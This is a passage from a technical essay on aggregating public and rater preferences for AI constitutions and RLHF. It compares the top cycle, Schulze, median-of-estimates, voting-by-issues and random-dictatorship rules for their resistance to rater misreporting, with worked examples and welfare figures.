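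OpenAI turned these gaps into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Its internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. No voting rule could have made this process strategyproof, because the reviewers weighed the participants' preferences when they made the final choice. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

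Other recent exercises are larger but less like a vote. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* summarises seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, mostly about how they use AI and whether they trust it. Agnew, the organisation's research director, writes that the organisation evaluates models against the answers. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about their hopes, fears and views on regulation. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

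Neither survey asked people to choose principles for a model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, objects that Claude's current constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic and so leaves less room for democratic argument. Collective Constitutional AI is still the clearest case in which public votes selected a constitution's text.

### Approval votes as majority margins

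Suppose everyone votes on every statement, and a pass counts as not agreeing. A rater's votes favour P over Q if she agrees with P but not with Q. People who agree with both, or with neither, favour neither statement. The majority margin is therefore

margin of P over Q = (number who agree with P) − (number who agree with Q)

because those who agree with both cancel out. If 40 of 100 people agree with both statements, 30 only with P and 20 only with Q, P has 70 approvals and Q has 60. The margin is 30 − 20, which is also 70 − 60.

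Majority cycles are impossible with such votes, since P would need more approvals than Q, Q more than R, and R more than P. The top cycle is the statement with the most approvals, or all the statements tied for the most.

Honest voting is a rater's best strategy if she considers each statement either acceptable or unacceptable and does not care which acceptable statement wins. Suppose an unacceptable statement is among the winners when she votes honestly. Voting falsely can only take approvals away from acceptable statements or give them to unacceptable ones. No acceptable statement can then overtake the unacceptable winner, so she cannot improve the chance that an acceptable one is finally chosen. This holds even if she knows how the developer will choose among the winners, whether by a fixed priority order or by a lottery with fixed weights.

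This is consistent with the earlier example in which a rater who liked two responses equally gained by lying. The other two raters in that example ranked all three responses, whereas here everyone's ballot has only two levels.

The strategyproofness result fails once a rater has preferences finer than agree or disagree. Suppose P and Q have 60 approvals each, and one of the people who approve both likes P better. Both statements win if she is honest, but P wins alone if she withdraws her agreement with Q. She prefers this outcome under the Fishburn comparison, and even under Kelly's more cautious one if she compares sets by their worst and best members. The theorem does not cover this lie because an agree-or-disagree ballot cannot record her preference for P over Q.

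The developer could treat a pass as a middle level between agreeing and disagreeing. Ballots would then contain more information, but cycles could return even with complete votes:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1** | agree | pass | disagree |
| **Rater 2** | disagree | agree | pass |
| **Rater 3** | pass | disagree | agree |

P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by two to one. A pass may also mean that the rater did not understand the statement. Placing it between the other two answers would then record a preference that the rater did not express.

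### When people see different statements

Cycles can also arise from approval votes if some are missing. Suppose three people each see two of the statements P, Q and R. The first agrees with P but not Q, the second with Q but not R, and the third with R but not P. Then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by one vote to none, so all three are in the top cycle.

Most votes in Collective Constitutional AI were missing. If everyone had cast 38 votes, spread evenly over the 275 remaining statements, only about 19 people would have voted on both statements in a typical pair. Most statements were popular, so many of those 19 would have agreed with both and not affected the margin. If 70 per cent of people agreed with each statement, independently of the other, about eight people would decide the result. With more than 37,000 pairs, the majority among these few voters would almost certainly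 differ from the majority of the whole population in some pairs, and the resulting cycles could put many statements in the top cycle.

A developer can avoid such cycles by ranking each statement by the share of its voters who agreed with it. In the three-person example, statements P, Q and R each have a share of one half. If the developer decides in advance who votes on which statements, raters who only distinguish acceptable from unacceptable statements still have no reason to lie. However, different people vote on different statements, so one statement may get a higher share because the people who saw it happened to be more inclined to agree.

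### Choosing many principles

Even with complete votes, the top cycle might return a single popular statement, but a constitution needs many. A natural extension returns the smallest dominant set with at least k statements, where the developer chooses k beforehand. When k is 1, this set is the top cycle. If the dominant sets contain 1, 4, 70 and 90 statements and k is 75, the extension returns the set of 90.

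The rule that returns the smallest dominant set with at least k statements is a robust dominant set rule. Suppose it returns the set X under some votes, and X is also dominant under other votes. X has at least k statements, so it is also a candidate under the other votes. Because dominant sets are nested, the set the rule returns under those votes must be X or a subset of X, so no statement outside X can win.

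For k above 1, the rule never returns a single winner, so it fails non-imposition. But Brandt and Lederer point out that robust dominant set rules are strategyproof whether or not they satisfy it. So if raters submit strict rankings, none of them can get a better set in Fishburn's sense by lying.

The Fishburn comparison means little here because it assumes that only one of the winners will be used, whereas a developer who writes a constitution adopts them all.

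In the earlier panel, rater 1 ranks ABC, rater 2 ranks CAB and rater 3 ranks BAC. When k is 2 and everyone is honest, A beats both other statements and B beats C, so the rule returns A and B. If rater 3 reports BCA instead, the three statements form a cycle and the rule returns all of them. Under the Fishburn comparison she is worse off, because the only change is the addition of her least favourite. But if she thinks C is also a good principle, just less important than the others, she prefers a constitution with all three and so benefits from misreporting.

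A ranking of single statements also cannot show how principles work together. A rater may approve of telling a model to answer briefly and of telling it to explain its reasoning in full, but think a constitution with both instructions would be worse than one with either alone. Huang and colleagues included principles independently and left the trade-offs to the model. They say these trade-offs would need much more human input in practice.

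Constitutional AI partly brings back a final selection, because the grading model judges a pair of responses by one principle at a time. If the developer draws the principle at random each time, adding C reduces the shares of comparisons that use A and B from a half each to a third each. Rater 3 might then regret her lie, but she would know the odds of the draw, which can make other lies worthwhile.

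A simpler rule, which adopts exactly k statements with the most approvals and breaks ties by a fixed order, gives some raters a more useful guarantee. A rater who only wants as many acceptable statements as possible has no reason to lie, because false votes can only lower acceptable statements or raise unacceptable ones, and neither increases the number of acceptable statements in the top k. The guarantee fails for a rater who cares about one principle more than the rest, since she can help it by withholding approval from other statements she accepts that compete with it for the last place.

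Choosing statements by approval count can also let a majority decide the whole constitution. If 60 people agree with ten statements and the other 40 agree with ten different ones, the ten most approved statements all come from the larger group. Group-aware consensus would give all twenty statements a score of zero if Polis identified the two groups correctly. Neither outcome is obviously right, and strategyproofness gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

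Duplicates matter more when the developer adopts many statements. Adding an exact copy of a statement never changes whether the other statements are in the top cycle. But if the developer adopts the ten most approved statements, three rewordings of one popular idea can take three of the ten places. Anthropic's team removed duplicates partly for this reason, although they thought keeping them might have better preserved majority opinion and were unsure whether they had made the right trade-off.

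### Voting on whole constitutions

The top cycle's guarantee has its ordinary meaning again if each alternative is a complete constitution, because the developer then adopts exactly one. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 51 people read two algorithm-generated constitutions and said which they would prefer personally and which they would prefer for governing AI behaviour for the US population. Majority rule is strategyproof when there are only two drafts, and if there were three or more, the developer could collect full rankings and apply the top cycle.

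A rater may prefer one of two constitutions for herself but think the other is fairer to everyone, so the developer has to say in the question which preference the vote is about. Raters also can't rank every possible constitution, since there are 184,756 ways to choose just ten statements out of twenty. Whoever drafts the shortlist therefore has much of the power over the result.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that a constitution should record lasting disagreement instead of resolving it. Drafters would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and revise the document repeatedly. This approach suits a set-valued rule, which can return several winners. If a vote on three wordings of a provision ends in a cycle, the developer could print all three and mark the provision as contested, although she would still have to decide what the model does in the meantime.

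In a computer simulation, the proposed process withstood bad actors making up half of the citizens, as long as 75 per cent of the members of the deliberative body had good intentions. The result depends heavily on that assumption about the body. The simulation tested whether bad actors can spoil the outcome, but a process can withstand them without giving an ordinary participant any reason to be honest.

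### The Habermas Machine and the Schulze method

Some public-input systems look for one statement that a group can share. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best known. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), its 5,734 participants preferred the statements it wrote to those of human mediators. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, explain how it uses voting:

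1. Group members write down their opinions on a topic, and a language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
2. For each member, another model predicts how she would rank the 16 drafts. The Schulze method picks a winner from these predicted rankings.
3. The machine repeats this until it has four winning statements.
4. The members rank the four themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's statement.

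Members then write critiques, which the machine uses to refine the result.

The Schulze method is a pairwise rule that compares alternatives by the paths of majority wins between them. The strength of a path is the smallest margin along it. An alternative x wins if, for every other alternative y, the strongest path from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest path from y to x. All the winners belong to the top cycle, because every member of the top cycle beats every outsider and no path leads back from an outsider to a member.

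The Schulze method uses the size of the margins, so it can often choose among the members of a cycle. By Brandt and Lederer's first theorem, this also means that it cannot be strategyproof. A panel with rankings abc, abc, cab, cab and bca shows how the method narrows a cycle. Here a beats b by 3, b beats c by 1, and c beats a by 1. The strongest path from a to b has strength 3 and the strongest path back has strength 1, so b loses. The strongest paths between a and c have strength 1 in both directions, so a and c both win.

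If rater 5 reports cba instead of bca, c beats both a and b and wins alone. She prefers c to a, so this lie counts as a gain under the Fishburn comparison, but it does not under the top cycle.

The top cycle could replace the Schulze method in the fourth step, where a group adopts one statement and the Fishburn comparison makes sense, but it might return three or all four statements and leave the choice to a lottery. It would help less in the second step, where the rankings are predictions, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) traces to personalised reward models. A member cannot submit a false ranking there, but she can change both the drafts and the predictions by exaggerating her written opinion, and no rule for counting rankings prevents that.

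Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze method for a different reason. The machine's designers chose it because adding exact copies of a statement does not affect the other statements' chances. Suppose the language model drafts one statement that insults a minority and 99 that are neutral. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, however many neutral drafts there are. Chooi and colleagues would rather let a group block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives. For example, 30 per cent of voters could block any statement that they all rank below the same 70 per cent of the alternatives.

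The top cycle would not protect the minority either, because the insulting statement is the Condorcet winner.

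## Other aggregation rules that resist misreporting

The top cycle chooses from a fixed list, so a developer still has to decide how the model should behave on prompts that nobody has labelled. Some researchers start from the trained model instead. They use each rater's labels to estimate what she values, and combine the estimates so that raters gain little or nothing by lying.

The developer describes each response by numbers called features, such as how detailed or friendly it is. Each rater has a weight for each feature, positive if she likes the feature and negative if she dislikes it. A response's value to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. This is a strong assumption, but it lets the developer predict her preferences on some prompts from labels on others.

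### Exaggerating a preference

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues consider a developer who estimates each rater's weights and trains the model to give the response with the highest total value. Suppose the features are detail and friendliness. Rater 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about friendliness, with weights (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b (3/4, 0).

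| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to rater 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value to rater 1 under false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total if rater 1 lies | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both raters are honest, the model gives a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike friendliness, the model gives b, which raises her true value from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers rater 2's from 1/2 to 0.

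Rater 1 does prefer b to a, so she has only exaggerated. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater with her true weights marks b 56 per cent of the time, and one with the false weights marks it 68 per cent. Her exaggeration would not change a majority vote between a and b, since each response has one supporter either way.

MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off rater, is also vulnerable to this lie. Suppose rater 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead. Response a is worth 1/2 to each rater, while b is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2, so the developer chooses a. If rater 1 reports the false weights (1, −1), she seems to get nothing from a, so the developer chooses b to help her.

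One liar can do far more damage when the other raters care only a little. Suppose 100 raters each value response a at about 0.01 and response b at 0, while one rater values b at 0.01 and a at 0. Response b also has a large amount of a third feature, which nobody cares about. If the last rater claims to value that feature at almost 1, b wins, and the total value falls from about 1 to 0.01. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would stop this lie, but the lie about friendliness would still work.

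Payments could remove the incentive to misreport. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions training schemes based on Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which charge each participant for the loss her report causes the others. Rater 1's lie about friendliness would reduce rater 2's value by 1/2, so rater 1 would pay 1/2 to gain 1/4. If she were honest, she would pay nothing, because with or without her report, rater 2 would get a. Such charges may suit companies that train a model together, but raters expect the developer to pay them.

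### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without payments, any strategyproof method can be k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that always picks one response and can pick any of at least three must be a dictatorship. Suppose one of five raters is the dictator and values response a at 1 and b at 0.99, while the other four value a at 0 and b at 1. The method picks a, for a total value of 1, although b would give 4.99.

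The bound also applies to lotteries. Suppose each of the five raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and 0 to everyone else, and all of them value a compromise at 0.99. Picking a rater at random and using her favourite gives a total value of 1, while the compromise would give 4.95.

If no response has a negative value for anyone, picking one of the k raters at random and using her favorite outcome achieves at least 1/k of the best policy's value. Each rater has a 1/k chance of getting her favorite outcome, so on average she gets at least 1/k of what the best policy would give her. No strategyproof method can guarantee a better ratio for all possible preferences.

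In the proof, each response has its own feature, so the model can increase one feature only by decreasing another. A method may do much better when the developer can adjust features separately.

### The median of estimated weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for this case called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.

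1. The developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to each rater's labels separately, which gives an estimate of that rater's weights.
2. Around each estimate, she marks out a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labels. More labels make the region smaller.
3. She takes the median weight for each feature across raters, and repeats this for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
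4. She values each policy by the worst of these possible medians.
5. She trains the policy whose worst-case value is highest.

The median limits what a rater can achieve by exaggerating. Suppose three raters' weights for friendliness are 3, 1 and −1. The median and the average are both 1. If the third rater claims a weight of −100, the average falls to −32 but the median is still 1.

This is not enough if the developer can't adjust the features separately. Suppose the model can only give the responses a and b from the table, and three raters have weights (4, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1). The medians are (1, 1), so a wins with a score of 1 against 3/4 for b. But the first rater prefers b, since her own weights give it 3 and give a only 2.5. If she reports (4, 0) instead, the median for friendliness falls to 0 and b wins.

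Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that policies can set each feature to any value in its range, independently of the others. The best policy for the median weights then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. With an odd number of raters, this amounts to a majority vote on whether to raise or lower each feature. A false report either changes nothing or moves a feature in the direction the rater dislikes. The assumption will often fail for text, since a more detailed answer is usually longer.

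If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. With finite data it is only approximately so. A rater who mildly likes friendliness may, by bad luck, produce honest labels that suggest she dislikes it, and exaggerating would protect her against that. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most she can gain is

c × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per rater and c is a constant. κ is larger when the pairs a rater labels reveal little about how much she would like some policy. The pairs have to cover every possible policy, because the developer can't know in advance which policy a lie would lead to. Collecting four times as many labels from each rater roughly halves the bound.

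Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the raters' average value falls short of the best possible:

c × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + c × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The factor κ* is like κ but concerns only the best policy. The bound still holds if raters exaggerate to protect themselves, because they have no reason to reverse the sign of a weight.

The first term shrinks as the number of raters grows, but the second grows in proportion to that number. To keep the second term steady, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs about four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total. Raters in Community Alignment, the dataset where people pick the best of four responses, made about 57 comparisons each, which is very few for a method that fits a separate model to every rater.

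The first term also depends on the median weight being close to the average. Suppose 60 per cent of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of −2. The median is 1, so the method raises the feature, but the average is −0.2, so lowering the feature would be better for raters overall. Hiring more raters would not correct this.

The bounds leave the constant c unspecified, so a developer who wants to know how much the raters in her own data could gain by misreporting would have to search for misreports that benefit them. An and Du describe the same kind of search for auctions run by neural networks, and warn that a weak search can make an auction look strategyproof when it isn't.

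### Describing a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the need to adjust features separately by looking at the choices a model makes. In their framework, each query offers the model two responses, x and y, and the model picks x with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for its own weights. The model's impact is the average over all queries of

(features of x − features of y) × (probability of x − 1/2)

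Suppose half the queries offer two responses that differ by one unit of detail, and the other half offer two that differ by one unit of friendliness. A model picks the more detailed response 90 per cent of the time and the friendlier one 30 per cent of the time. Its impact is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for detail and 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1 for friendliness. For a rater who gives detail a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of 3, the model is worth 2 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.1 more than tossing a coin for each query.

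A developer can calculate every rater's welfare from the impact alone. In this example, the possible impacts form a square that runs from −0.25 to 0.25 for each feature. Other mixes of queries give other shapes, but the shape is always convex, which means that the average of any two possible impacts is also possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have any impact strictly inside the shape and can come arbitrarily close to any impact on its edge. The developer can therefore replace a lottery over several models with one model that is equally good for every rater.

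They also give a test for strategyproofness, which a rule passes if each rater in effect receives her favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other raters' reports. The top cycle with a uniform draw fails this test. In the earlier panel with rankings ABC, CAB and BAC, rater 3 can get A for certain or an equal chance of all three responses. If she reports honestly, she gets A even when she would prefer the lottery.

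### A vote on every query

Voting by issues, a family of rules that hold a separate vote on each query, passes the test. A vote for x must never make x less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the query. Within these limits, the developer can use different rules for different queries, such as a simple majority for style and a two-thirds majority for safety.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all these rules are strategyproof. A rater's welfare is a sum over queries, and her vote on each query affects only that query's term. An honest vote is best for her on every query, so honest voting is best overall. Unlike the top cycle's guarantee, this one holds for raters who maximise expected value and know exactly how the developer will use their votes.

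Under the top cycle, rater 3 in the panel above could gain by marking C over A. Under voting by issues, the same lie affects only queries that offer A and C. It makes the model give C in some cases where she would rather have A, and it does not help B, her favourite.

Majority cycles cause no difficulty either, because the model can pick A over B, B over C and C over A as long as no query offers all three. But this setting leaves out the problem that the top cycle addresses, which is how to choose one response out of very many, as a real language model must. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries does not rule out these majority votes, because it assumes that voters can have any preferences, whereas here their preferences must be linear in the features.

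A developer can't ask every rater about every query, so she would have to predict most votes from estimated weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues skip this step by assuming that raters report their weights directly. In practice, estimation errors could give raters the same reason to exaggerate as they have under the median method.

### Random dictatorship in one model

Random dictatorship picks a rater by lottery and chooses the model she likes best. The developer has to set each rater's odds in advance but can publish them, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is picked.

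Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a form of voting by issues in which the probability of a response equals its share of the votes. If 60 of 100 raters prefer x on some query and each rater is equally likely to be drawn, the model gives x 60 per cent of the time. The direct method is to train a separate model for each rater and draw one at random. A single model can replace this lottery because of the result on impacts. Its answers to particular queries may differ from the lottery's, but every rater's overall welfare is the same, or as close as the developer wants.

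Choosing a random rater's favourite lets minority views influence the model in proportion to their support, which many people would consider fair. But the rule gives no extra weight to compromises. In the panel with rankings ABC, CAB and BAC, the top cycle returns A alone, while this rule returns A, B and C a third of the time each.

The worst case is much more serious. Suppose 99 raters prefer an answer with a flashing animation by 1 unit each, and one rater with epilepsy prefers the plain answer by 200 units. Always choosing the plain answer is worth 50.5 units more in total than tossing a coin. Random dictatorship chooses it 1 per cent of the time, which is about 49.5 units worse than tossing a coin. Majority rule never chooses it, which is 50.5 units worse than tossing a coin.

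Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed odds and any chosen fraction, some preferences make random dictatorship achieve less than that fraction of the best possible welfare. This is consistent with the earlier guarantee that picking a rater at random is at most k times worse than the best policy, because that guarantee requires values that are never negative. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to the coin toss, so a rater's welfare can fall below zero.

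### How RLHF can be manipulable and nearly strategyproof

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, while Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as labels become deterministic, meaning that raters always mark the response they prefer. Both results are correct, and they differ because the papers make different assumptions about what a rater can misreport and how she produces her labels.

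Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labels are noisy. A rater who only slightly prefers b marks a almost as often as b, so the frequency of her labels shows how strongly she prefers b, and she can exaggerate by marking b more often. Without noise, an honest rater always marks the response she prefers. Her labels then show only which response that is, so she can misreport only by marking the one she likes less.

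How the developer uses the labels also matters. The table shows how often the model gives b in the first example, where rater 1 has true weights (1, 0) and false weights (1, −1).

| Raters' labels | Training | Rater 1 is honest | Rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | The model gives b as often as raters mark it | 47% | 53% |
| Noisy | The model always gives the response with the higher score | 0% | 100% |
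| Deterministic | The model gives b as often as raters mark it | 50% | 50% |

With noisy labels, rater 1's lie moves the share of labels for b from just under half to just over half. This slightly changes a model that matches this share, but it makes a model that always gives the higher-scoring response switch to b. With deterministic labels, she marks b whether she uses her true weights or the false ones, so the lie has no effect.

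Deterministic labels are not enough if the model always gives the highest-scoring response, as in the example of Alice's lie under the Borda count, or if the labelled queries differ from those the model will receive, as in the medical warning example.

Wojtowicz and colleagues agree that RLHF is manipulable when labels are noisy. They show that a rater always gains by exaggerating her preferences, and that more exaggeration is always better. In practice, this means always marking the response she prefers, even if she prefers it only slightly. Many developers would call that careful labelling. If every rater labels this way, the result is the strategyproof rule.

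They also bound how far the model's impact is from that rule's impact. If all raters count equally, the distance is at most

A × the average of e^(−m) over raters

where A is the average size of the feature difference between the two responses in a query, and m is the rater's smallest difference in value on any query. The term e^(−m) is 1 divided by the odds that she marks the response she prefers on her most uncertain query.

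These odds vary greatly. The participants who repeated comparisons after three days made the same choice 68 per cent of the time, which is the rate we would expect if people marked the response they prefer 80 per cent of the time. The odds are then 4 to 1 and the bound is A/4, which guarantees very little because no model's impact can be larger than A/2.

In one of the datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, people choosing between kidney patients were much more consistent. They changed their answer on only 6.9 per cent of repeated questions, which suggests odds of about 27 to 1 and a bound of A/27. Both calculations are optimistic because they treat every query as equally easy, while the bound depends on the hardest one.

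### What random dictatorship costs on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the welfare loss from random dictatorship on four datasets of human choices. For Community Alignment, they kept the 2,387 raters with at least 20 responses, reduced the text of each response to 15 interpretable features, and used each rater's choices to estimate her weights on these features. The other three datasets covered kidney allocation, food donations, and the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare.

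The table shows how much welfare random dictatorship loses compared with the model that maximises average welfare. The average split is the share of people on each side of a typical choice.

| Dataset | Average split | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 71 to 29 | 41.8% |

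The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided. On Community Alignment it is a quarter of the possible welfare, which is large but far from the unlimited loss in the theorem. An unlimited loss would require a few people with very strong preferences opposing a large majority with weak ones, a pattern that Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find in these data.

When choices were close to deterministic, random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than pooled RLHF or the model with the highest average welfare. But all three left some Community Alignment raters worse off than a coin toss would have.

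These figures depend on how well the estimated weights describe people. On Community Alignment, the weights correctly predicted 74.5 per cent of choices held back from the fitting. Letting each feature have a curved effect raised this to 77.3 per cent but made the predicted probabilities less accurate. If the curved version were true, a developer who assumed straight-line effects would lose about 4 per cent of the welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues also note that their guarantees become approximate if training changes the model's features or if the features leave out something people care about.

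A developer worried about the people who do worst can set a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to raters who would otherwise fall below the minimum. On Community Alignment, the minimum protected everyone, but accommodating a few raters lowered the average for the rest. A minimum also gives raters a reason to seem worse off than they are. MaxMin-RLHF aims for the highest minimum that everyone can reach, and rater 1 manipulated it by pretending to get nothing from response a.

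### The four rules side by side

The top cycle needs no features or estimated weights, and it is the only one of the four rules that picks a set of winners from a list. The other three give guarantees about expected value, which the top cycle cannot do once raters know the odds of the final selection.

| | Top cycle | Median method | Voting by issues | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What raters report** | A label on every pair from a fixed list | Enough labels to estimate a weight for each feature | A vote on every query, or weights that predict it | Their favourite response, or weights that predict it |
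| **What comes out** | A set of winners, which needs a final selection | One policy | A probability for each response to each query | A lottery, or one model that is equally good for every rater |
| **Guarantee** | No lie leads to a better set under the Fishburn comparison | The possible gain from a lie shrinks as each rater gives more labels | No lie raises a rater's expected value | No lie raises a rater's expected value |
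| **Main conditions** | Strict preferences, and a final selection that ignores the labels and whose odds raters do not act on | Linear preferences, and features that the model can adjust separately | Linear preferences, two responses per query, and accurate reports | Odds fixed in advance; linear preferences if one model replaces the lottery |
| **Main cost** | It may return many winners, including one that every rater ranks below another | It needs many labels per rater, and can go wrong when the median differs from the average | A majority with weak preferences can override a minority with strong ones | It lost 16 to 42 per cent of welfare on four datasets, and has no worst-case limit |
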